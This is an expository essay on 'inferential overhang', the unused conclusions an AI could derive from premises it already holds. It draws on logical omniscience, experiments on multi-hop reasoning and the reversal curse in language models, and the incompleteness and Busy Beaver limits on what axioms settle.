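# Unused inferential overhang: how much more an AI could prove from what it already holds

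## The question: what an AI could prove from what it already holds

Deductive reasoning starts from accepted statements and derives others that must be true if those are. Mathematics is the purest case, because mathematicians prove everything from a short list of axioms. They have so far proved only a small part of what those axioms imply. Similarly, an AI system that contains those axioms, or a large stock of facts about medicine or engineering, has drawn only a small part of the conclusions that follow from them. Some of the remaining conclusions would be worth having, and the system could reach some of those by reasoning alone, with no new data. "Inferential overhang" is a name for the worthwhile conclusions it could reach this way.

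Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) discusses a well-known version of the puzzle, raised by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Patel wondered why models with nearly all of human knowledge in memory had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. A moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much, he thought, would notice two causes of the same symptom and see a cure. The post's writer had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them, but was less sure by 2025. Patel's premise no longer holds for the best systems. Still, the quip and the worry behind Patel's question are both claims about the size of an overhang, and neither can be right or wrong until somebody defines what would count as part of it.

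### Three premises and what follows from them

An axiom is a statement that a reasoner takes as given. A rule of inference lets the reasoner derive a new statement from earlier statements of a certain form. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, restates David Hilbert's definition of proof from about a hundred years ago. Under this definition, a proof is a sequence of formal statements in which each statement B either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". Logicians call this rule of inference modus ponens. A statement is provable, and so a theorem, if some proof ends with it.

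Here is a case small enough to work by hand. Take three premises:

1. The pump has lost power.
2. If the pump has lost power, the tank is not filling.
3. If the tank is not filling, the boiler will run dry.

Applying modus ponens to lines 1 and 2 gives line 4, "the tank is not filling". Applying it to lines 3 and 4 gives line 5, "the boiler will run dry". The boiler's owner would want to know line 5, and none of the premises states it.

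With modus ponens alone, the derivation stops here because no remaining pair of lines fits the rule. But ordinary logic has other rules. One lets a reasoner join any two statements with "and", which yields "the pump has lost power and the tank is not filling", then "the pump has lost power and the pump has lost power", then the conjunction of those two. The reasoner can join each new line to every older one, so the list grows very fast and never ends. Another rule lets the reasoner write "A or B" whenever A is already a line, for any B, which yields "the boiler will run dry or Lisbon is in Norway". All these steps are valid. The deductive closure of the three premises is everything that follows from them, which includes the premises themselves, lines 4 and 5, and infinitely many lines that nobody would want.

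Any system with ordinary logic has infinitely many theorems, and a program a few lines long can print new ones until the disk is full. The boiler's owner would gain nothing from the theorems after line 5. So the claim that an AI could prove far more theorems than it has proved cannot be about their total number. The number of *worthwhile* theorems per unit of computation, however, can differ between reasoners or from one year to the next.

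### What follows, what is within reach, and what is worth having

It helps to give the pieces letters. Let C be the deductive closure of what a system holds. Let R be the set of statements that the system can actually reach from the same starting point, with a given method of search and a given budget of computation. Let W be the statements worth having, and D the ones the system has already drawn. The inferential overhang is then whatever lies in both R and W but not in D:

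overhang = (R ∩ W) − D

Chess shows that an answer can be in C without being in R. The rules of the game settle whether White can force a win, so the answer is in C, and plenty of people would like to know it, so it is also in W. But *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) estimates that perfect play on the ordinary board would take roughly 10^60 computational steps. Unless someone finds a far better method, the answer is not in R for any machine, so it is not part of any machine's overhang. Anyone who notices the final zero can immediately conclude that 83,190 is composite, so that statement is in R, but hardly anyone has a use for it, so it is not in W.

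The overhang is still hard to measure. R changes with the budget and the method. W depends on who is asking and for what, and a statement that seems useless today may be the missing step in a proof somebody wants next year. Even in mathematics, where C is indisputably rich, inferring a large overhang from that richness requires an estimate of R, which C does not provide.

For R to lie inside C, the system must also reason without error. A language model that writes out an argument in ordinary prose can take an invalid step, reach a false conclusion and state it as confidently as it would a theorem. Conclusions reached this way do not count as any kind of overhang.

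### Logical omniscience

Philosophers met a version of this problem long before anyone had a language model to worry about. Formal theories of knowledge, in the tradition that the logician Jaakko Hintikka began in 1962, describe what an agent knows by the ways the world might be for all she can tell. She knows a statement if it is true in every world she considers possible. Now suppose she knows that the pump has lost power, and knows that if it has, the tank is not filling. Both are true in all of her possible worlds. Then in each of those worlds the tank is not filling either, and by the definition she knows that as well. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, write the general principle with K for "the agent knows that":

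(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

In the possible-worlds model of knowledge, an agent knows everything that follows from what she knows. She also knows every truth of pure logic, since those truths hold in all worlds. The model therefore cannot represent someone who knows the premises but has not yet worked out what follows from them.

Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience*, gives the most absurd form of the result, that whoever knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) knows all of its theorems. Alan Turing criticized the same assumption in a passage that Aaronson quotes. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume all the consequences of a fact come to mind together with the fact, and that this is one reason people deny a machine could ever surprise them. If the assumption were true, no reasoner, human or otherwise,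 would have any inferential overhang.

One way to keep the model is to change what it represents. Hintikka considered reading K as "it follows from what the agent knows", though he did not favour it. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque built on that reading to distinguish implicit from explicit belief. An agent's explicit beliefs are the ones she actually has, and her implicit beliefs are everything that follows from them. Anyone who accepts the three premises of the boiler example implicitly believes line 5, and believes it explicitly once they do the two steps. In these terms, overhang is the part of implicit belief that is worth making explicit and takes little enough work to derive.

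That still leaves explicit belief without a theory. Halpern and Pucella compare four repairs. A modeller can list the statements the agent knows, require that she be aware of a statement before she counts as knowing it, or let her entertain impossible worlds, in which lines 1 and 2 are true and line 4 is false. The fourth repair, algorithmic knowledge, fits computers best. It gives the agent a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" about a given statement, and she knows the statement if the answer is "Yes". If the procedure has a time limit, the statements that change from "?" to "Yes" when the limit rises are those she could already have established with more time.

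Halpern and Pucella also report that, for any finite set of statements, each of the four approaches can describe an agent who knows exactly those statements. Because the approaches can describe a reasoner who stops anywhere, they don't help predict where a particular reasoner will stop. The approaches are no longer equivalent once the agent has to consider at least one genuine world possible, as she must when probabilities are involved.

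Aaronson retells an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Someone asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591 can answer fairly quickly, but probably can't answer when asked for the prime factors of 1591. Yet the two answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether the person knows the factors. Aaronson suggests that much of what people call knowing is knowing *how*, which means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Multiplication and factoring are different families, so a person can have a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring.

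This is more useful here than the four repairs because it separates two kinds of ignorance. Aaronson points out that a person may not know the factors of a very large number because no fast method for finding them exists. That person has no feasible way to derive the answer, even though the axioms settle it. He also considers whether 432,150 is composite, which is hard for someone who treats it as just another large number but trivial for someone who notices that it ends in zero. The word "overhang" is meant to describe the position of someone who has the easy method but has not noticed that it applies.

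Aaronson does not claim to have solved the problem of omniscience. His account works best in the limit where questions grow without bound, but real questions have a fixed size. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks there may be no realistic model of limited access to one's own information, because what an agent can retrieve may depend on details of her cognitive machinery that have no simple higher-level description. If so, we would have to run a given AI system to find out its overhang.

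### What "overhang" means

Writers on AI use "overhang" for several different gaps. The oldest common use concerns hardware. In *Hardware overhang*, by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, it means that when somebody writes the software for a powerful AI system, the world already has enough machines to run many copies, so many such systems soon follow the first. "Compute overhang" is used more loosely. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers give the phrase several incompatible definitions, and advises people to avoid it or define it every time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" for how quickly leading laboratories could raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to, and a comment on the AI Impacts blog recalls that others have used it to mean only that running a trained model is cheap. More recently, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment*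 (2026) put "capability overhang" into circulation for the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them.

In nearly all of these, something valuable is already in place, and change could come quickly once a missing ingredient arrives. That ingredient is software for hardware overhang and mostly users' habits for OpenAI's capability overhang. For inferential overhang, the premises are in place and the missing ingredient is computation spent on reasoning from them.

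"Inferential overhang" is not an established term. The nearest older idea, from outside mathematics, is "undiscovered public knowledge", a phrase the information scientist Don Swanson used in the 1980s. Malliaraki, writing for the OECD, describes it as knowledge that exists in the unrevealed connections between bodies of published work. Inferential overhang differs in that it concerns a particular system with a particular method and budget, rather than a literature and its readers.

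### Reasoning longer and reasoning better

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Letting a model write longer chains of reasoning or make more attempts increases inference compute but leaves the model unchanged. Replacing the model with a newer one changes the method of search. Either change can produce new theorems, so it is easy to mistake one cause for the other.

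A reasoner who factors 1591 by trying the primes in order fails with the first eleven, from 2 to 31, and succeeds with the twelfth, 37. If this reasoner gives up after ten trials, the factors are overhang, because two more divisions would have produced them. Another reasoner notices that 1591 is 1600 − 9, a difference of two squares, and immediately gets 43 and 37. Both reasoners start from the same arithmetic and reach the same result, but the first would not have found the shortcut by dividing for longer.

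Suppose a new model proves a theorem from axioms that an older model also held. The proof shows that the theorem follows from those axioms, but not that the older model could have proved it. The only way to find out is to run the older model again with a larger budget. Only what the older model gains from the larger budget is its overhang, even though both models may be drawing on the same unused consequences of the axioms.

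Unused overhang is not always easy to distinguish from new ability. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) tracked how much text models produced while answering and credited almost all of the improvement in reasoning since GPT-4 to hidden instructions or to training that made models reason step by step without a prompt. Later models have made the title's claim out of date, but part of a new model's gain may still come from longer working that its predecessor could also have done if asked. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that used a fixed dataset to improve its own pretraining beyond what the original human-collected data had provided. No new human-collected data went in, but retraining produced a different model, so the improvement is not overhang in the old one.

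Stored theorems also blur the line. *Goedel Machines*, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, allows the program to add theorems to its own axioms to speed itself up. This doesn't change the closure. But a reasoner that has stored "if the pump has lost power, the boiler will run dry" gets from the power failure to the warning in one step instead of two, and with a fixed budget such savings can let it prove statements it otherwise couldn't.

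All of this assumes that we can say what a system holds, which is hard for language models. Training leaves a model with billions of numerical settings and no list of premises. *Inside-Out*, a study of hidden factual knowledge in these models, notes that the literature has no well-defined notion of what a language model knows, and proposes one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points out that when a model fails, it may have lacked the fact, or it may have had the fact and reasoned from it incorrectly, and only the second is a failure of inference.

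Formal mathematics removes much of this uncertainty. Working mathematicians do not write in Hilbert's format, and Nesterov knows of nobody who has tried to submit an article written strictly in it. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, makes the format practical. A person or an AI writes the proof as code, and a small trusted program verifies each step. Because the axioms are explicit and the rules are fixed, when a statement in Lean has no proof yet, the reason is either that the axioms do not yield one or that nobody has found it, never that a fact about the world is missing.

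## What a language model knows but does not infer

When a language model fails on "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", it may not know that John Lennon performed the song or that Yoko Ono was his wife. Or it may know both facts and fail to combine them. Only the second kind of failure is evidence of overhang, but a tester can't tell which kind occurred from the wrong answer alone, so they have to first check whether the model knows both facts.

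### Measuring the gap in one model

Researchers call the *Imagine* question a two-hop question. The first hop leads from the song to Lennon, the "bridge entity", and the second leads from Lennon to Ono. To find out why a model fails, a tester asks about each hop separately and keeps only the questions where the model gets both hops right. The tester then asks the combined question twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once letting the model write out its reasoning first, which is called a "chain of thought". The model is the same both times, so any improvement from writing is overhang, provided the answers are worth having.

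One correct answer is weak evidence that a model holds a premise. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ask the model for each fact in several phrasings and also ask each sub-question separately. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed the usual single check failed this stricter one. Earlier studies would have counted all of those cases as failures or successes of inference, even though the model did not reliably have the facts.

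A correct answer to a question that combines two facts can also mislead, because the model may not have combined them. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can say "Paris" because the two names often occur together, without using the fact that the tower is in France. One control is to delete part of each question and discard any question the model still answers correctly.

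Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester puts 1,000 two-hop questions to a model and gets these results:

| | Model holds both premises | Model lacks at least one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Right at once | 330 | 40 | 370 |
| Right after written reasoning | 540 | 60 | 600 |

The last column shows 630 immediate failures. In 360 of these, the model lacked a premise, and longer reasoning won't help much. In the other 270, it had both premises but failed to make the inference. These are 45% of the questions for which it had both premises, and written reasoning recovers a net 210 of them. The middle column shows that the model also answered 40 questions correctly without having both premises, a tenth of the questions in that column. If guesses and shortcuts work equally often in the first column, about 60 of its 330 immediate successes are not inferences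 either.

### The reversal curse

The best-known gap of this kind involves inference from a single premise. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented celebrities and wrote short factual sentences about them, with 30 facts for each word order and 30 paraphrases of each fact. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, meaning they continued its training on the new text. When the training text put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model supplied the name when given the description 96.7% of the time. When the text put the name first, the model's accuracy on the same task was zero, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

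The same researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. They asked it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

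The models could reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, so they had the rule but failed to apply it to facts absorbed in training. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was, without being taught that separately.

Researchers soon found ways to reduce the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, the second time backwards with names left intact, and got far better results on reversal tasks. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders largely removes the failure, and attributes it to word order rather than to difficulty understanding inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves,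 for a simplified model, that if the training data contain only the forward direction, the trained model gives the correct reversed answer the same score as every wrong one.

These remedies probably don't make a model infer anything. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods on four reversal tests and found that models succeeded only when training had required them to predict the entity they would later have to retrieve. Their probes of the models' internals suggest that the models store the two directions of a fact separately. If so, training gave the improved model "B is A" as an additional premise, and the old model's overhang is unchanged.

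### Combining two facts without writing

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two hops inside LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, they changed the song in the prompt from another title to "Superstition" and checked whether internal signals for "Stevie Wonder" became stronger, which happened in about 70% of cases. To test the second, they artificially strengthened that signal and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the one it gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder, which happened in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

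These averages are not far above 50%, but the results vary a lot by question type. For up to 23% of the types, the researchers found the pathway in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

When a model correctly answers a question that combines two real facts, it may have inferred the answer or read it somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, therefore taught models fictional facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The combined question would then be where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the 693 such chains, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn the skill. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. All four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, learned the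 separate facts and could usually answer the combined question when they wrote out the steps. When they answered without writing out the steps, they did no better than chance.

The placement of facts within the model does not seem to explain the failure. A language model of this type (a transformer) passes its input through a stack of layers, once for each piece of text it produces. If the fact about Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than the fact about Russ's marriage, the model retrieves the marriage only after passing the layer where it could have looked up the birthplace. Facts scattered at random would be in the right order half the time, so accuracy would be around 50%. Actual accuracy was far from 50%, and forcing the facts into the right order did not help.

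Balesni and colleagues then found that accuracy without written reasoning rose above zero when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when only one fact was fictional. In one test of the last condition, they taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked who created each person's favourite language. Across 17 such data sets, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the old ones about 65%, and answered roughly 20% of the combined questions without written reasoning. If it had combined every pair of facts it recalled, it would have answered about 65%, so it made somewhat under a third of the inferences available to it.

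Some inference also happens during training. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) showed that models can infer and state a fact that no single training document contains. In one experiment, the training text gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could afterwards say that the city was Paris, without written reasoning. This differs from a two-hop question because many documents support the same conclusion, whereas each premise of a two-hop question is useless without the other.

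### What has closed by 2026 and what has not

Small current models still clearly show the gap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 20 two-hop chains. The models got 19 or 20 of the 20 right on each single hop but only 11 to 14 on the combined questions. A typical error was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Even the scores of 11 to 14 may overstate the models' ability to combine facts, since the chains include the Eiffel Tower question. In a multilingual test, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found a smaller gap, with models failing up to 18% of two-hop questions after answering both parts correctly.

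In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. Some of the people also appeared in statements that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend. For those people, the best training mixture raised accuracy on new two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, to 76%. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% under every mixture, even where the model recalled 97% of the single facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see an entity in combined contexts during training before it can reason about that entity without writing out the steps.

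In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that this condition is too strict. They trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts, only some of which also appeared in two-hop combinations. The model could use a first fact it had seen only alone, as long as it had seen the second in combinations. If it had seen the second fact only alone, it failed, however long it was trained. They think the lower layers find the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers have only learned to turn a finished answer into output and cannot look up another fact. When they passed the signal through the same layers twice, so that the layers that did the first lookup could also do the second, the model succeeded on all the combinations.

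This fits the result that Balesni and colleagues left unexplained. Their fictional people were new to the model, but the real programming languages had presumably appeared in many combinations during the original training, so the model had practice with the second hop. It had no such practice when both facts were fictional. The same reasoning applies to the invented biographies, where an unexposed person's friends and enemies were also unexposed. This interpretation combines results from three different set-ups, two of which used toy-sized models, and no single experiment establishes it.

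Writing the steps down gets around the obstacle because the bridge entity becomes part of the text, and the model can start the second lookup from there. Yu and colleagues measured how much this helps in open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using questions about the dates and order of historical events. Three models had 88% to 90% accuracy on the individual facts. On questions needing two facts, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. Chance could explain the difference between the first two, but is unlikely to explain DeepHermes-3's higher failure rate. DeepHermes-3 had been trained to imitate written reasoning, while Qwen3's training had rewarded correct final answers.

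Even the best of these results got much worse as questions required more facts. Qwen2.5 failed 70% of the questions that needed four facts and 81% of those that needed eight. The instructions allowed some reasoning, but only one to four sentences. When the researchers let Qwen3 reason at length, it corrected 23 of its 32 failures at depths of four, six and eight facts. It still failed about a fifth to a quarter of the questions at each depth. The samples are small, and the researchers attributed 28% of the 251 failures they reviewed across the models to formatting or scoring faults.

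Retraining also helped, mostly on questions that needed no more facts than the practice questions did. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers and training strengthens what led to the good ones. This reduced Qwen2.5's failure rate on eight-fact questions to 72% when the practice questions needed at most six facts, and to 36% when they included eight-fact questions. The improvement is substantial, but retraining produces a new model.

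The evidence is thinner for the leading systems. Balesni and colleagues tested commercial models released up to the spring of 2025 on real facts and found that they still did better with written reasoning, though the margin may have been shrinking as models grew. They left out models built to reason before answering, because testers can't always stop such models from doing so. These models also make the silent gap matter less in practice than it did in 2023, because most two-hop questions people ask now get written reasoning, which usually produces the right answer.

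But someone has to ask the question. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and a model does not work through them unprompted. Failures go unseen when no user has asked about the conclusion. The experiments described so far give little evidence of how many such conclusions there are, because the tester always knows the answer in advance.

### The same gap across a literature

In 1986, Don Swanson found a gap of this kind in the medical literature. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, reported that patients had thicker blood and stickier platelets. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and hardly anyone had read both. Swanson put the findings together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He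 called connections like this one "undiscovered public knowledge."

Swanson's argument linking fish oil to Raynaud's has the structure of a two-hop question, with blood chemistry as the bridge. His conclusion does not strictly follow from his premises, because fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter, or thick blood might be a symptom rather than a cause. Swanson had a hypothesis worth testing, but it took a trial in patients to show where it held. In 1989, a small controlled trial by DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah found that fish oil delayed the onset of attacks in patients with primary Raynaud's, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

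A recent case with AI is similar. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of language-model agents that read papers, propose experiments and analyse the results, while people do the laboratory work. Robin looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye become bad at clearing away debris. It proposed looking for drugs that make the cells clear more, and arrived at ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. The drug had the predicted effect in cultured cells, but that is still far from restoring a patient's sight. Robin also saw the results of a first round of tests before it proposed ripasudil, so it did not infer the idea purely from what was already known.

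A model trained on both of Swanson's literatures would have all his premises, but it would have learned them from separate documents. Balesni and colleagues found that models failed to combine fictional facts learned this way without writing out their reasoning. This may partly answer Patel's question about why models with so much in memory had made so few connections. A system like Robin avoids the problem by retrieving papers, setting them side by side and writing out what follows, but it still needs somebody to name a disease.

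### Why drawing every conclusion is dangerous outside formal systems

If models infer too little, one remedy is to make them draw the conclusions and then learn them. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) starts from seed texts and has the model generate further statements that each text implies or contradicts. The method then picks out a set of statements that are probable and consistent with one another, and fine-tunes the model on them. The paper calls a model complete if, whenever it gives a high probability to P, and P implies Q, it also gives a high probability to Q. It calls a model coherent if the statements to which it gives high probability are compatible. (A later section takes up other ways of training a model on its own conclusions.)

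The second condition is there for good reason. In classical logic, a single contradiction entails every statement whatever. Suppose that the boiler's owner has two maintenance logs that disagree:

1. The pump has lost power.
2. The pump has not lost power.
3. The pump has lost power or Lisbon is in Norway. (This follows from line 1, by the rule that lets a reasoner add "or B" to any line.)
4. Lisbon is in Norway. (Line 3 offers two possibilities and line 2 rules out the first.)

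In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction, including "the pump is safe to touch". A mathematician who found a contradiction in a set of axioms would replace the axioms. But a model's training text is full of contradictions, because it includes rival theories, old and new editions, and people's mistakes. The deductive closure of that text contains every sentence, so the closure is useless. "Paraconsistent" logics block the derivation by giving up one of its rules, but they also lose some good inferences.

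Uncertain premises can make a valid conclusion unreliable even when they don't contradict each other. If Q follows from P alone, Q is at least as probable as P. But a conclusion that needs two premises can be less probable than either. If each premise is 90% likely, the probability that both are true can be as low as 80%, and so can the probability of the conclusion. Each further premise can lower it again.

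The same thing happens with steps. Suppose that a reasoner gets each step right 99% of the time and that the errors are independent. The probability that a chain of *n* steps contains no error is then 0.99ⁿ. For 100 steps this is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

so only about 37% of such chains are wholly sound. The figure drops below half at 69 steps, and at 1,000 steps about one chain in 23,000 survives. To have 90% of 100-step chains come out sound, the reasoner would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

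Real errors are not independent, and a chain with a bad step can still end in a true statement. A reasoner may also notice a mistake and backtrack, which could partly explain why Qwen3's failures stayed roughly level across depths once it could reason at length. But a reasoner that stores its conclusions and builds on them can extend its chains indefinitely, and an early error spreads to everything derived from it.

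Checking each step does the most to make long chains of inference reliable. If one step in a hundred is wrong, and a checker catches 99% of the bad steps and the reasoner repairs them, the error rate falls to one in ten thousand, and about 99% of 100-step chains are sound. A computer can check a step in a formal proof in a fraction of a second, but checking a claim about fish oil may require a clinical trial that takes a year.

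## What the axioms settle in principle

Given unlimited time, a computer that can check any formal proof can also find every theorem. Under Hilbert's definition, a proof is a finite text whose validity a program can check mechanically. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, treats this checkability as the one property that every formalization of proof must have.

### A program that lists every theorem

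Fix a set of axioms and an alphabet of k symbols for writing proofs. The program repeats three steps forever:

1. Generate the next string of symbols, taking all strings of one symbol first, then all strings of two, and so on.
2. Check whether the string is a valid proof from the axioms.
3. If it is, print its last line.

Nearly all the strings are gibberish. But every theorem has a proof of some finite length n, and only k + k² + … + kⁿ strings have n or fewer symbols, so the program reaches the proof in finite time and prints the theorem.

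Running a program that lists a theory's theorems may never show that a statement has no proof. If a statement has not appeared after a year, either it has no proof or its shortest proof is longer than any checked so far, and the output is the same in both cases. A theory is "decidable" if some program always stops with a correct yes or no when asked whether a statement is a theorem. Listing the theorems does not by itself provide such a program.

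A theory is complete if, for every statement S, it proves either S or "not S", and consistent if it never proves both. Every complete, consistent theory whose proofs a program can check is decidable, because a program that lists everything the theory proves will eventually list either S or "not S".

### Incompleteness and undecidability

Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. The strengthened theorem applies to any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list and which includes the basic arithmetic of whole numbers, with addition and multiplication. For any such theory, there is a statement about whole numbers that the theory can neither prove nor refute.

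The theorem fails without these conditions. An inconsistent theory proves everything. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would give a complete theory, but no program could recognise its axioms, so nobody could check its proofs. Arithmetic without multiplication is complete.

A version of Gödel's theorem follows quickly from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always determine whether a given program eventually halts on a given input. Suppose such a program H existed. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

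Suppose a theory can express "program p halts on input x" and proves only true statements of this kind and their negations. Suppose also that a program can list everything the theory proves. If the theory were complete, the listing program would eventually print either the statement or its negation for every p and x, which would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so the theory must leave some such statement unsettled. The program in that statement never halts, since a record of a halting run would serve as a proof that it halts.

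Alonzo Church and Turing also showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether it can be proved from logic alone. Similarly, for any consistent theory with enough arithmetic, no program can decide which sentences are theorems.

An AI system is a program, so these results apply to it. Treating programs as Turing formally defined them relies on the Church–Turing thesis, and Nesterov knows of no seriously proposed counterexample to it. If an AI accepts a statement only when it has a proof from a fixed set of axioms, a larger model, a longer run or better training will not let it settle any statement those axioms leave open. Nor can anyone train it to determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Human mathematicians who keep to the same axioms have the same limits.

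The AI could still prove that a *particular* statement is independent, as mathematicians have often done. It could also adopt a new axiom, but anything it could prove only with that axiom would not have been overhang before.

### Two statements that set theory cannot settle

Most mathematicians work, at least officially, in ZFC, which is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) plus the axiom of choice. The continuum hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Gödel showed around 1940 that ZFC cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent.

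Some people doubt that the continuum hypothesis has a definite answer, but the other example concerns a number with a definite value. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that has a fixed number of internal states and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Tibor Radó defined the Busy Beaver function in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine with two symbols can take before halting, starting from a blank tape. The values for two to five states are 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. In July 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin of research on the function, recorded a complete translation of the five-state proof into Lean. Marcelo Fornet had made much of the translation with the AI model Claude.

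Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell whether a given n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. If it were still running after that, it would never stop. Proving the value of BB(n) therefore requires proving that each non-halting n-state machine runs forever.

One can build a machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF cannot prove that the machine runs forever. If the machine has N states, ZF cannot prove the value of BB(N) either. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) points out that ZF cannot even prove any specific upper bound on BB(N).

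The smallest known machine of this kind has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson's first one, from 2016, had 7,910, and the record stood at 432 from August 2025 until October 2026. Four new records followed within eleven days, the last by Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October. People using ChatGPT set two of the four, and the three smallest machines have formal proofs written with Claude's help in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The limit is the same for ZFC, because adding the axiom of choice doesn't change what ZF can prove about such machines.

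The first Busy Beaver value that ZF cannot settle therefore lies between BB(6) and BB(215), inclusive. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) reports Aaronson's conjecture that ZFC fails to settle the values by BB(20) and Peano arithmetic by BB(10). In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson lowers the suggestion for ZFC to seven, eight or nine states. Nobody has proved any of these guesses.

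### Why no formula limits the length of proofs

Even when a statement does follow from the axioms, its length gives no usable limit on how long its proof might be. Suppose that a theory is undecidable, and suppose that there were a computable function f such that every theorem of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. The following program would then decide the theory:

1. Take a statement S and count its symbols, n.
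2. Compute f(n).
3. Run the listing program on every string of up to f(n) symbols, then stop.
4. If S appeared, answer "provable". Otherwise, answer "not provable".

Step 3 ends because there are finitely many such strings. The answer "not provable" is correct because, if S were provable, it would have a proof of at most f(n) symbols, which the program would have found. So the program always stops with the right answer. That contradicts the assumption that the theory is undecidable, so f cannot exist.

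So any computable limit on proof length, based on the theorem's length, is too low for some theorem. It must be too low for infinitely many, because if it failed for only finitely many, raising it at their lengths would give a computable limit that worked for every theorem.

The derivation measures a proof's length in symbols, and it would not work if length were measured in lines. Pudlak notes that a proof with few lines can contain very large formulas. There may therefore be infinitely many strings with a given number of lines, so step 3 might never end.

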